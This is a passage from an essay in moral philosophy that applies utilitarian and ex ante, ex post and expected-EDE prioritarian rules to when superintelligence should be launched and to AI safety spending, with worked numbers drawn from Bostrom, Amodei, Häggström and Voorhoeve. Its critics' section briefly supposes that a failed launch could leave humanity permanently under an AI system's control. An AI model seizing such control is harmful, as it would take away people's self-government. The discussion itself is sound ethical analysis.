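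If wellbeing were measured only by remaining years of life, everyone killed at launch would have a wellbeing of zero. An ex post prioritarian with γ = 1 or more would then reject any risk of immediate death, however small, while an ex ante prioritarian would still favour launching soon to help the old.

Bostrom calls the fourth answer the "full cup" view, because it treats a person as a cup that life fills by about the age of 70. On this view, most of the extra 1,400 years are worth little, so a successful launch loses much of its value. The old have little to lose from a failed launch, since they have already had most of the life that counts. The young could lose a great deal, and they also gain priority because they may never reach 70. Bostrom agrees that launch dates should be much later if this view is right.

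For example, suppose a 30-year-old has a four-in-five chance of reaching 70 without superintelligence and would otherwise die at 50. A successful launch would guarantee that she reaches 70, and years after that add nothing. The break-even risk is now 10% for utilitarians and ex ante prioritarians, and 8% or 6% for ex post prioritarians with γ = 1 or 2. How we count long lives can therefore matter far more than which version of prioritarianism we choose. (A better quality of life after the launch would raise these figures.)

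Bostrom argues against the full cup view. People may think life after 70 adds little because old age now often brings pain, illness and loneliness, but he assumes superintelligence would cure these. Even today, many old people place a high value on living longer. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

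This is a good reason to doubt that life loses its value at 70, but it doesn't show that the thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the fiftieth. The 97% figure depends on that assumption.

### The price of waiting a year

Governments and companies more often face a choice about when to launch superintelligence than whether to launch it. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the people alive.

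Suppose the risk of launching now is 10%, the 0.75% of people who will die within a year are all 70, and everyone else is 30. A successful launch gives everyone still alive 1,400 more years of life. If the launch is delayed a year, the 70-year-olds die before it happens, but it may be safer for everyone else. The table shows how many percentage points the risk must fall during that year for the delay to be worthwhile.

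| Rule | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Ex post | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Ex ante, if we know who will die | 2.1 | No reduction is enough |
| Ex ante, if everyone is alike and nobody knows who will die | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Expected EDE, counting only the living | 2.1 | No reduction is enough |

With a delay, each 70-year-old loses a 90% chance of 1,400 years of life, and each 30-year-old gains the same number of years if the delay prevents a catastrophe. Because the number of years is the same, the utilitarian compares only the number of people in each group, weighted by these probabilities. The delay must therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.75% × 0.9 ÷ 99.25%, or 0.68 percentage points.

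Here, priority to the worse off favours a later launch. The ex post prioritarian would delay for a smaller reduction in catastrophic risk than the utilitarian would require, because people who die because of the delay die at 70, while those who die in the catastrophe die at 30. Extending a life from 70 to 1,470 years is worth 79% as much as extending one from 30 to 1,430 years if γ = 1, and 42% as much if γ = 2.

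This result depends on who dies during the year. If the people who died were 10 years old instead of 70, the ex post prioritarian would require a reduction of 0.87 points with γ = 1 and 2.1 points with γ = 2. Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger, even on the ex post view, when delay would lead to the deaths of many children in poor countries.

If the ex ante prioritarian knows who will die during a delay, she assigns those people an expected level of 70 if the launch is delayed. Everyone else has an expected level of 1,290 under an immediate launch, so she gives little weight to further gains for them, even though they might die at a level of 30. With γ = 2, removing their entire 10% risk would provide only about three-quarters of the benefit needed to make up for the delay.

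If everyone is alike and nobody knows who will die, each person has a 0.75% chance of dying during the wait. Everyone's prospects are then equal, so the ex ante prioritarian agrees with the utilitarian again. This is the difference between known and statistical victims, on a much larger scale because the possible gain is so large.

In reality, doctors can predict some deaths but not most. The next table keeps the number of deaths the same but spreads the risk over a larger group of 70-year-olds.

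| Share of people who are 70 | Chance that each dies during the year | Ex ante, γ = 1 | Ex ante, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 100% | 2.1 points | No reduction is enough |
| 1.5% | 50% | 0.89 points | 1.2 points |
| 7.5% | 10% | 0.69 points | 0.70 points |

The ex ante case for launching sooner than a utilitarian would recommend thus rests almost entirely on people who are very likely to die soon. Even for them, it assumes that cures arrive as soon as a launch succeeds. If the cures took another five years, the people who died because of a one-year delay would be those who die in the sixth year from now, and hardly anyone can say today who they are. The reduction in catastrophic risk needed to justify the delay would then be close to what a utilitarian would require.

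The expected EDE prioritarian requires a large reduction for a different reason. If the delayed launch succeeds, a few people will have died at 70 and everyone else will live to 1,430. She gives this inequality heavy weight whether or not anyone could have identified the victims beforehand. A catastrophe creates less inequality because nearly everyone dies at 30.

All these figures leave out the extra year of life that people get from waiting, even if the launch then fails. Including that year lowers the utilitarian's required risk reduction to 0.61 points and the ex post prioritarian's to 0.44 points if γ = 1. If γ = 2, the ex post prioritarian would wait even if the risk didn't fall, because one more year for people who might die at 31 outweighs the long lives that the 70-year-olds would miss.

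Bostrom's own models make a short delay look more costly. They reproduce a life expectancy of 40 years by having one person in forty die each year, which is more than three times the actual death rate. In his basic model, waiting is worthwhile while the risk falls each year by more than

m₀(1 − p) − m₁

where p is the current risk of a launch, m₀ is the yearly death rate before it and m₁ is the death rate after a success. At a risk of 10%, this is 2.2 points with his death rate and 0.6 points with the actual one. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the correction matters most for delays of a year or two.

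### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a delay of about this length, though not for a halt to training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and companies in democracies, and eventually governments around the world, to coordinate on the pace of progress.

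In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also acknowledges the downside of going slowly. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

He doesn't say how far a slowdown would lower the risk. If the risk is 10% and 1.5% of people die over two years, the utilitarian in the example above would accept the slowdown only if it lowered the risk by at least 1.4 percentage points. The ex post prioritarian would require 1.1 points if γ = 1 and 0.57 if γ = 2. An ex ante prioritarian who could name all the people who will die would require 4.2 points if γ = 1. Halving the risk to 5% would satisfy all four. If γ = 2, it would not satisfy an ex ante prioritarian with the same list of names, or an expected EDE prioritarian even without the list. A reduction of one point would satisfy only the ex post prioritarian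 with γ = 2.

These figures probably overstate the losses from Amodei's proposal, because they leave out any benefits from AI during the delay. He expects progress to continue during that time, though more slowly.

Bostrom and Amodei disagree more about when to take extra time than about whether to take it. Bostrom expects a pause to help most once the powerful system exists. Amodei thinks developers can already learn an almost endless amount from current models about how to build AI well. If Amodei is right, taking time now may lower the risk almost as much as taking it later, without requiring anyone to keep a finished and dangerous system under control.

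In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the view that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that developers can make the risks much worse but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make them very small. For a prioritarian, this disagreement about how much careful work lowers the risk often matters more than the choice of γ. If two years of careful work would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, none of the rules in the example supports a two-year delay, unless we also count the extra years of life before the launch.

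A slowdown may also fail to happen, or happen only in some places. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful developers or into military programmes. He thinks a leading company can avoid most of these dangers by using its head start for extra precautions, but such a pause lasts only until a competitor catches up. In the worst case, people would die waiting for cures and the launch would be no safer.

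### Criticisms of Bostrom's approach

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. According to Häggström, the bold claim is that we should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows if only existing people count. Bostrom does say that his analysis implies no particular policy. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. He has also told critics that he doesn't endorse the restriction to existing people as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view.

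That is a reasonable way to do philosophy. But Häggström has a point about presentation, since the paper's abstract says without qualification that developing superintelligence is like surgery and not like roulette. A reader who remembers only that sentence will miss the assumption it depends on.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery analogy raises the same issue, because surgeons need a patient's consent even when the operation is in her interest. However, a majority vote wouldn't settle the conflict between the old and the young, because if the old and ill outvoted the young, the young could still complain that others had gambled with their lives.

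An online critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, Bostrom's simplest model would favour killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% could each expect another 1,400 years of life, which most people would find appalling. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some egalitarians care about the very unequal lives a lottery would produce, even if everyone had an equal chance.

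In this reply, Bostrom comes close to drawing the distinction between the ex ante and ex post views. Suppose again that everyone is 30 and would otherwise live to 70. An ex ante prioritarian accepts both a lottery that kills 97% of people and a 97% risk that everyone dies. An ex post prioritarian rejects both, and her limit for each is again 78% if γ = 1 and 42% if γ = 2. Only the expected EDE prioritarian treats the two cases differently. She accepts a risk of up to 97% that everyone dies, but has the same limits as the ex post prioritarian for the lottery.

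She can therefore explain why someone might agree to the surgery and refuse the lottery. But the critic who raised the objection thought the shared risk was worse, because the survivors of a lottery could have descendants. These prioritarian rules can't support that judgement if they count only people who already exist.

Other critics pointed out that a failed launch might lead to something worse than death, such as survival under the permanent control of an AI system or of whoever commanded it. If one failure in ten left everyone with a lifetime level of 5 instead of 30, the utilitarian and ex ante thresholds would fall only from 97.1% to 97.0%. The ex post threshold would fall from 78% to 75% if γ = 1, and from 42% to 28% if γ = 2. Someone with a steep ex post view therefore needs to know how failures would turn out as well as how likely they are.

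Häggström's most important objection is that the average person alive today would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. If a 30-year-old with 40 years left refuses that risk because of her own well-being alone, all the added centuries must be worth less to her than about five ordinary months. She would have to hold something close to the full cup view. It seems more likely that she doubts the promise of a long life or cares about something besides her own lifespan.

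Bostrom considers people's concern for each other. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. Giving priority to the old would slightly favour delay, because the people they care about are mostly younger than they are. But this covers only concern for people already alive. Häggström and many of Bostrom's other critics also care about future generations. A launch that killed everyone would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay of a year or two would hardly affect their prospects.

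## Later generations who are expected to be richer

Humanity might survive an AI catastrophe under the lasting control of an AI system, leaving later generations badly off. If nothing like this happens, they will probably be much better off than people are today. Prioritarians therefore have to decide how much people today should give up to protect people who will probably live better than they do.

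This section assumes that the same number of people will live later whether or not there is a catastrophe. Whether it is also good to create well-off people is a separate question. Holtug notes that prioritarianism seems even more demanding than total utilitarianism on that question.

### A cake of uncertain size

In *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, Adler and Treich (2016) study this problem with a cake that two generations share. A planner fixes the first generation's share before anyone knows how big the cake is, and the second generation gets whatever remains. Both generations get the same well-being u from the same amount of cake, and the planner doesn't discount the future.

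If K is the unknown size of the cake, c is the first generation's share and E stands for the expected value, the three planners choose c to maximise the following sums:

- Utilitarian: u(c) + E[u(K − c)]
- Ex ante prioritarian: g(u(c)) + g(E[u(K − c)])
- Ex post prioritarian: g(u(c)) + E[g(u(K − c))]

All three would cut a cake of known size in half. Now suppose that the cake is equally likely to be 100 or 300 and that well-being is the square root of consumption.

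| Rule | First generation's share | Left if the cake is small | Left if the cake is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 68 | 32 | 232 |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 75 | 25 | 225 |
| Ex ante, γ = 2 | 78 | 22 | 222 |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 63 | 37 | 237 |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | 60 | 40 | 240 |

The utilitarian gives the first generation much less than half of the average cake, because an extra slice would do the second generation so much good if the cake turned out small. Economists call this precautionary saving. Under her division, the first generation has a well-being of 8.2, while the second has either 5.7 or 15.2, which averages 10.4. The ex ante prioritarian regards the second generation as better off and moves some cake back to the first. The ex post prioritarian gives extra weight to the case in which the second generation ends up at 5.7, so she saves more than the utilitarian.

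Adler and Treich prove that if people become more willing to take a fixed-size gamble as they get richer, as economists usually assume, the ex ante prioritarian gives the first generation at least as much as the utilitarian does. The ex post result needs a more complicated condition. The result holds for Atkinson functions combined with well-being functions like the square root, but Adler and Treich also describe functions for which it fails when the cake is small. Moving the zero of the well-being scale can reverse the ex post result but not the ex ante one.

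Both results still hold if the planner learns the size of the cake after a first decision and can then divide the rest with that knowledge. In the example, the expected EDE prioritarian chooses a first share of just over 68 for either value of γ, very close to the utilitarian's.

Adler and Treich have climate change in mind. Utilitarians can already argue that an uncertain future is a reason to use less energy now. Ex post priority strengthens that argument and ex ante priority weakens it.

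### Paying now for safety later

Spending on AI safety seems to have the same structure. Suppose people today are at 60, and there is one later person for each of them. Later people will be at 90 if AI goes well, but there is a 10% chance that a lasting loss of human control leaves them at 20. A safety measure would lower that chance to 9%. The table shows the most that each person today should give up for the measure.

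| Rule | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ex ante | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Ex post | 0.90 | 1.37 |

The ex ante prioritarian agrees with the utilitarian when the same person makes the sacrifice for safety and benefits from it. Here she asks for a smaller sacrifice than the utilitarian does, because the people who make it are at 60 and the people who benefit have an expected level of 83. She would ask for a larger one than the utilitarian only if the probability of the bad future were above about 43%, since later people would then have worse prospects than people today.

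The parallel with the cake is imperfect. Saved cake reaches the second generation whatever the size of the cake, while the safety measure helps later people only if it prevents a disaster. The first generation's choice doesn't affect how big the cake is either, but people today can make an AI disaster more or less likely. (Adler and Treich acknowledge that in many real problems the future risk grows with present consumption.)

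The ex post result also becomes less general. In the cake model, the planner can take as much from the first generation as she likes, so the two generations end up at fairly similar levels. The safety measure starts from people's current level. If they were at 40 instead of 60, the ex post prioritarian would ask for only about 0.6 units from each of them, less than the utilitarian's 0.7, because the measure benefits later people across the whole range from 20 to 90, and their average weight is lower than that of someone at 40. So an ex post prioritarian can favour large sacrifices for later generations and still object to imposing them on the poor.

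### Prospects that belong to nobody in particular

The ex ante figures rely on a person who would be at 90 if AI goes well and at 20 if it goes badly. There may be no such person among later generations. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives the example of a policy of cutting carbon emissions. The policy would be slightly worse for the 8 billion people alive now, and trillions of people two centuries from now would live much better. But they would be different people from the ones who would have lived without the policy. Similarly, the arrival of powerful AI would change who has children with whom, and when, so different people would be born in the distant future depending on whether AI goes well or badly.

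Gustafsson's doubt about Lillian's level of well-being in a world where she never lives therefore applies to most later people. He regards this as a general problem for ex ante views and mentions two fixes that Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey suggested. One counts non-existence as zero well-being, and the other uses a person's expected well-being given that she exists.

Ex ante prioritarianism gives bad advice if it counts non-existence as zero. In one case from Voorhoeve's *Equality for Prospective People* (2021), a single child will be born, and George is twice as likely as Fred to be that child. We can ensure either that whichever of them is born has a well-being of 60, or that Fred would have 90 and George 45. Fred's expectation is 20 and George's is 40 under the equal arrangement, while both are 30 under the unequal one. An ex ante prioritarian would choose the unequal arrangement to make up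 for Fred's lower chance of being born. Voorhoeve finds this choice unconscionable and argues that nobody has a claim to a higher chance of existing.

The safety measure does worse if the outcome of AI determines who is born. Suppose one person will be born into a later generation if AI goes well, and a different person in their place if it goes badly. If non-existence counts as zero welfare, the measure raises the first person's expectation from 81 to 81.9 and lowers the second person's from 2 to 1.8. With the logarithm, the second person's loss counts more than nine times as much as the first person's gain. The ex ante prioritarian would therefore oppose the measure even if it were free, because it makes a miserable person less likely to be born.

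The other, more promising repair applies g to each possible person's conditional expected well-being and multiplies the result by her chance of existing. That well-being is the average of her levels in the outcomes where she exists, weighted by how likely those outcomes are. If different people would live in the good and the bad future, each has only one possible level, either 90 or 20. Nobody has an expected level of 83, so the formula gives the same answers as the ex post one. The ex ante prioritarian would then ask each person today for up to 0.90 units if γ = 1 and 1.37 if γ = 2.

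She would therefore assess people already alive by their average prospects, but distant generations by how well off they end up. Children conceived before the good and bad futures diverge would count like people already alive. She would also prefer that the same people be born however AI turns out. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone lives at level 90 and a 10% chance that someone lives at level 20. This prospect scores as well as a certain 83 if the same person would exist in both cases, but only as well as a certain 77.4 if a different person would exist in each. It seems strange to give anything up to ensure that the same person exists, since the level in each outcome is the same either way.

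She could avoid this by treating each place in the future population as a person. The place has an expected level of 83 whoever fills it, which restores the lower payments of 0.50 and 0.36. The second generation in the cake model works like this if who belongs to it depends on the size of the cake. But places are not people, and the best argument for the ex ante view was that it does what is better for each person. Nobody who ends up at 20 ever had a chance of 90. We would also need to say which places in the two futures correspond. If we match them by order of birth, they may have roughly equal prospects, but if we match them by how well off their occupants are, the bottom place has much worse prospects than the top one.

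A third option is to apply ex ante prioritarianism only to people who will exist in any case. This avoids the problem of ownership, and Bostrom similarly restricts his analysis to people who already exist. But if the safety measure benefits only later people, this view gives no reason to sacrifice anything for it. It would also reject Pummer's carbon policy, because the only people it counts are those who would lose slightly. A prioritarian who takes this option needs another principle for later generations.

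### Two children, only one of whom will be born

Voorhoeve's main case supports using conditional expectations. A woman will have one child, whose well-being will be 30 unless we develop a treatment. Treatment A would raise it to 90 if the mother develops one of two equally likely types of a condition, but would do nothing if she develops the other. Treatment B would raise it to slightly below 60 in either case.

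In one version, the child will be Chad whichever type she develops. Voorhoeve thinks we should choose A because it gives Chad the better prospect. In the other version, the child will be Dylan if she develops the first type and Ed if she develops the second. Treatment A could benefit only Dylan, so we could not tell Ed that we had gambled for his sake. Voorhoeve thinks we should choose B as long as doing so lowers total expected well-being only slightly.

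| Rule | Chad | Dylan or Ed |
|---|---|---|
| Ex post | B | B |
| Ex ante, conditional on existence | A | B |
| Ex ante, by place | A | A |

(With the logarithm, the prioritarians in the table choose B only if it puts the child above 52.) Only the conditional version of ex ante prioritarianism matches Voorhoeve's judgements about both cases. The difference between the cases is the one he and Otsuka drew between one patient and a group of patients, except that here the two people with opposing interests will never both exist.

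Otsuka describes a case with two possible people, only one of whom will ever exist, in which one outcome seems better than another. Prioritarians can explain this judgement because they care about how badly off a person is in absolute terms. Egalitarians seem unable to, because the two people never both exist, so neither is ever worse off than the other.

O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, replies that egalitarians can explain it. According to Harvard's summary of the article, he thinks egalitarians fundamentally want to avoid arbitrary inequalities, whether or not the people concerned exist together. It can therefore matter that someone is worse off than a person who could have existed instead.

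Voorhoeve reached a similar conclusion. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, he and Fleurbaey combined a person's final well-being with her conditional expected well-being, but compared only people who exist together. He now thinks that we should also avoid inequality between all people who have a chance of being born. Choosing A makes the world much more welcoming to Dylan than to Ed, while choosing B makes it equally welcoming to both with little loss.

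This extension needs a limit, because almost anyone is worse off than some person who could have existed. Voorhoeve counts only people who might be born given the choice we make, and gives an inequality between two of them less weight if one is much less likely to be born than the other. With this limit, an egalitarian can object to a gamble on AI that would leave later people either rich or badly off, even if everyone alive at the same time would fare equally well. The people in the bad future could complain that the gamble was never for their benefit. On the original competing-claims view, no one had this complaint when everyone shared the same fate, so the argument for a risky AI launch is weaker for later generations than for people alive now.

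The philosopher Jacob Nebel objects that such views can lead us to choose a policy that turns out worse in every state. Suppose that under one option Ian exists in both states, with a wellbeing of 90 in the first and 30 in the second. Under the other, Hal exists in the first state with slightly more than 90, and Ian exists in the second with slightly more than 30. Wellbeing is higher under the second option in both states, but Voorhoeve chooses the first because it gives Ian a good prospect. A conditional ex ante prioritarian who uses the logarithm makes the same choice, unless the second option adds more than about seven units in each state. Voorhoeve answers, as a defender of the kidney lottery might, that an outcome is worse if it came from an unfair choice. But it is hard to see who is treated unfairly if Hal is born, since he has an excellent life and Ian never exists.

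Nebel, in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, proposes person-affecting prioritarianism. As Voorhoeve sets it out, a person has a complaint only if another choice would have left her better off and the choice we made did not maximise her conditional expected well-being. Complaints from worse-off people are stronger. If nobody has a complaint, we should do what is best overall.

This view could be very unfavourable to later generations when applied to AI. If refusing to pay for safety changes who will be born, nobody in the bad future could have lived better under another choice, so nobody there has a complaint. People alive today would have a complaint if they had to pay and got nothing for it. Under this view, they should then not pay, however many later people would be at 20. This seems a strong reason not to use the view for choices with effects far in the future.

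### Counting people without naming them

Ex post prioritarians have less trouble here because they never need a possible person's expected well-being. Adler's extension of the view compares two outcomes with equally many people by adding up transformed well-being in each, whoever those people are. If the numbers differ, he subtracts a constant for each person who exists. A policy's score is then

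Σᵢ Σ_b ρᵢ(b) × [g(w(b)) − g(w₀)]

where ρᵢ(b) is the probability that person i exists and has life b, w(b) is the well-being of that life, and w₀ sets the constant. Total prioritarians put w₀ at the level of a life exactly as good as never existing, and critical-level prioritarians put it higher. Adler doesn't choose between them, and he doesn't have to when the number of people is fixed, because the constants cancel out.

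He defends this formula by arguing that if prioritarians can normally ignore how well past generations lived, it would be odd if they had to find out because a policy might change who is born. Only additive formulas of this kind let a prioritarian ignore the past in both situations. They also satisfy Dominance, so the ex post prioritarian can keep her reasons for judging by outcomes when she considers later generations.

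### Priority and longtermism

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, roughly the view that the effects of our most important choices on the far future matter more than their effects in the near term. They claim their case holds even if we give priority to the worse off. Later people are expected to be richer, so benefits to them would count for less, but there may be so many of them that the lower weight doesn't change the conclusion.

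We can test the reply with the levels used above. Suppose the bad future has a probability of 10%, and we can either raise one poor person from 20 to 21 today or lower that probability by one in a million. The table shows how many later people there would have to be for the two options to be equally good. In the last column, the good future is ten times as good and the bad one stays at 20.

| Rule | Good future at 90 | Good future at 900 |
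|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 14,000 | 1,100 |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 32,000 | 13,000 |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | 61,000 | 49,000 |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 58,000 | 45,000 |
| Ex ante, γ = 2 | 230,000 | 1,800,000 |

The ex ante rows treat each place as a person. These numbers are tiny compared with the population of even one future generation, so the claim holds on both versions if the money reduces the risk by one in a million. If the money reduces it by only one in a trillion, every number in the table is a million times larger. The ex post prioritarian with γ = 2 then needs about 50 or 60 billion later people, while the ex ante prioritarian needs 230 billion or 1.8 trillion.

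The claim is much more secure on the ex post version. If a million people will live later, lowering the probability of catastrophe by one in a million replaces, in expectation, one life at 20 with a life at 90. Any ex post prioritarian must think this better than raising one person from 20 to 21, so a million later people are always enough for her to prefer reducing the risk, however steep her g is. For an ex ante prioritarian, the number of later people needed has no such limit. With γ = 2, she also cares less about protecting later people the better their lives would be without a catastrophe.

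The ex post limit depends on how bad the bad future is. If its victims would be at level 40, they would be better off than the poor person we could help today, and a steep enough g would favour helping that person however many later people there were. Longtermists who accept ex post priority therefore have most reason to prevent futures in which people would be at least as badly off as the poorest people now. Ex ante prioritarians should reach the same conclusion if they use conditional expectations, because a bad future centuries from now would contain different people from a good one.
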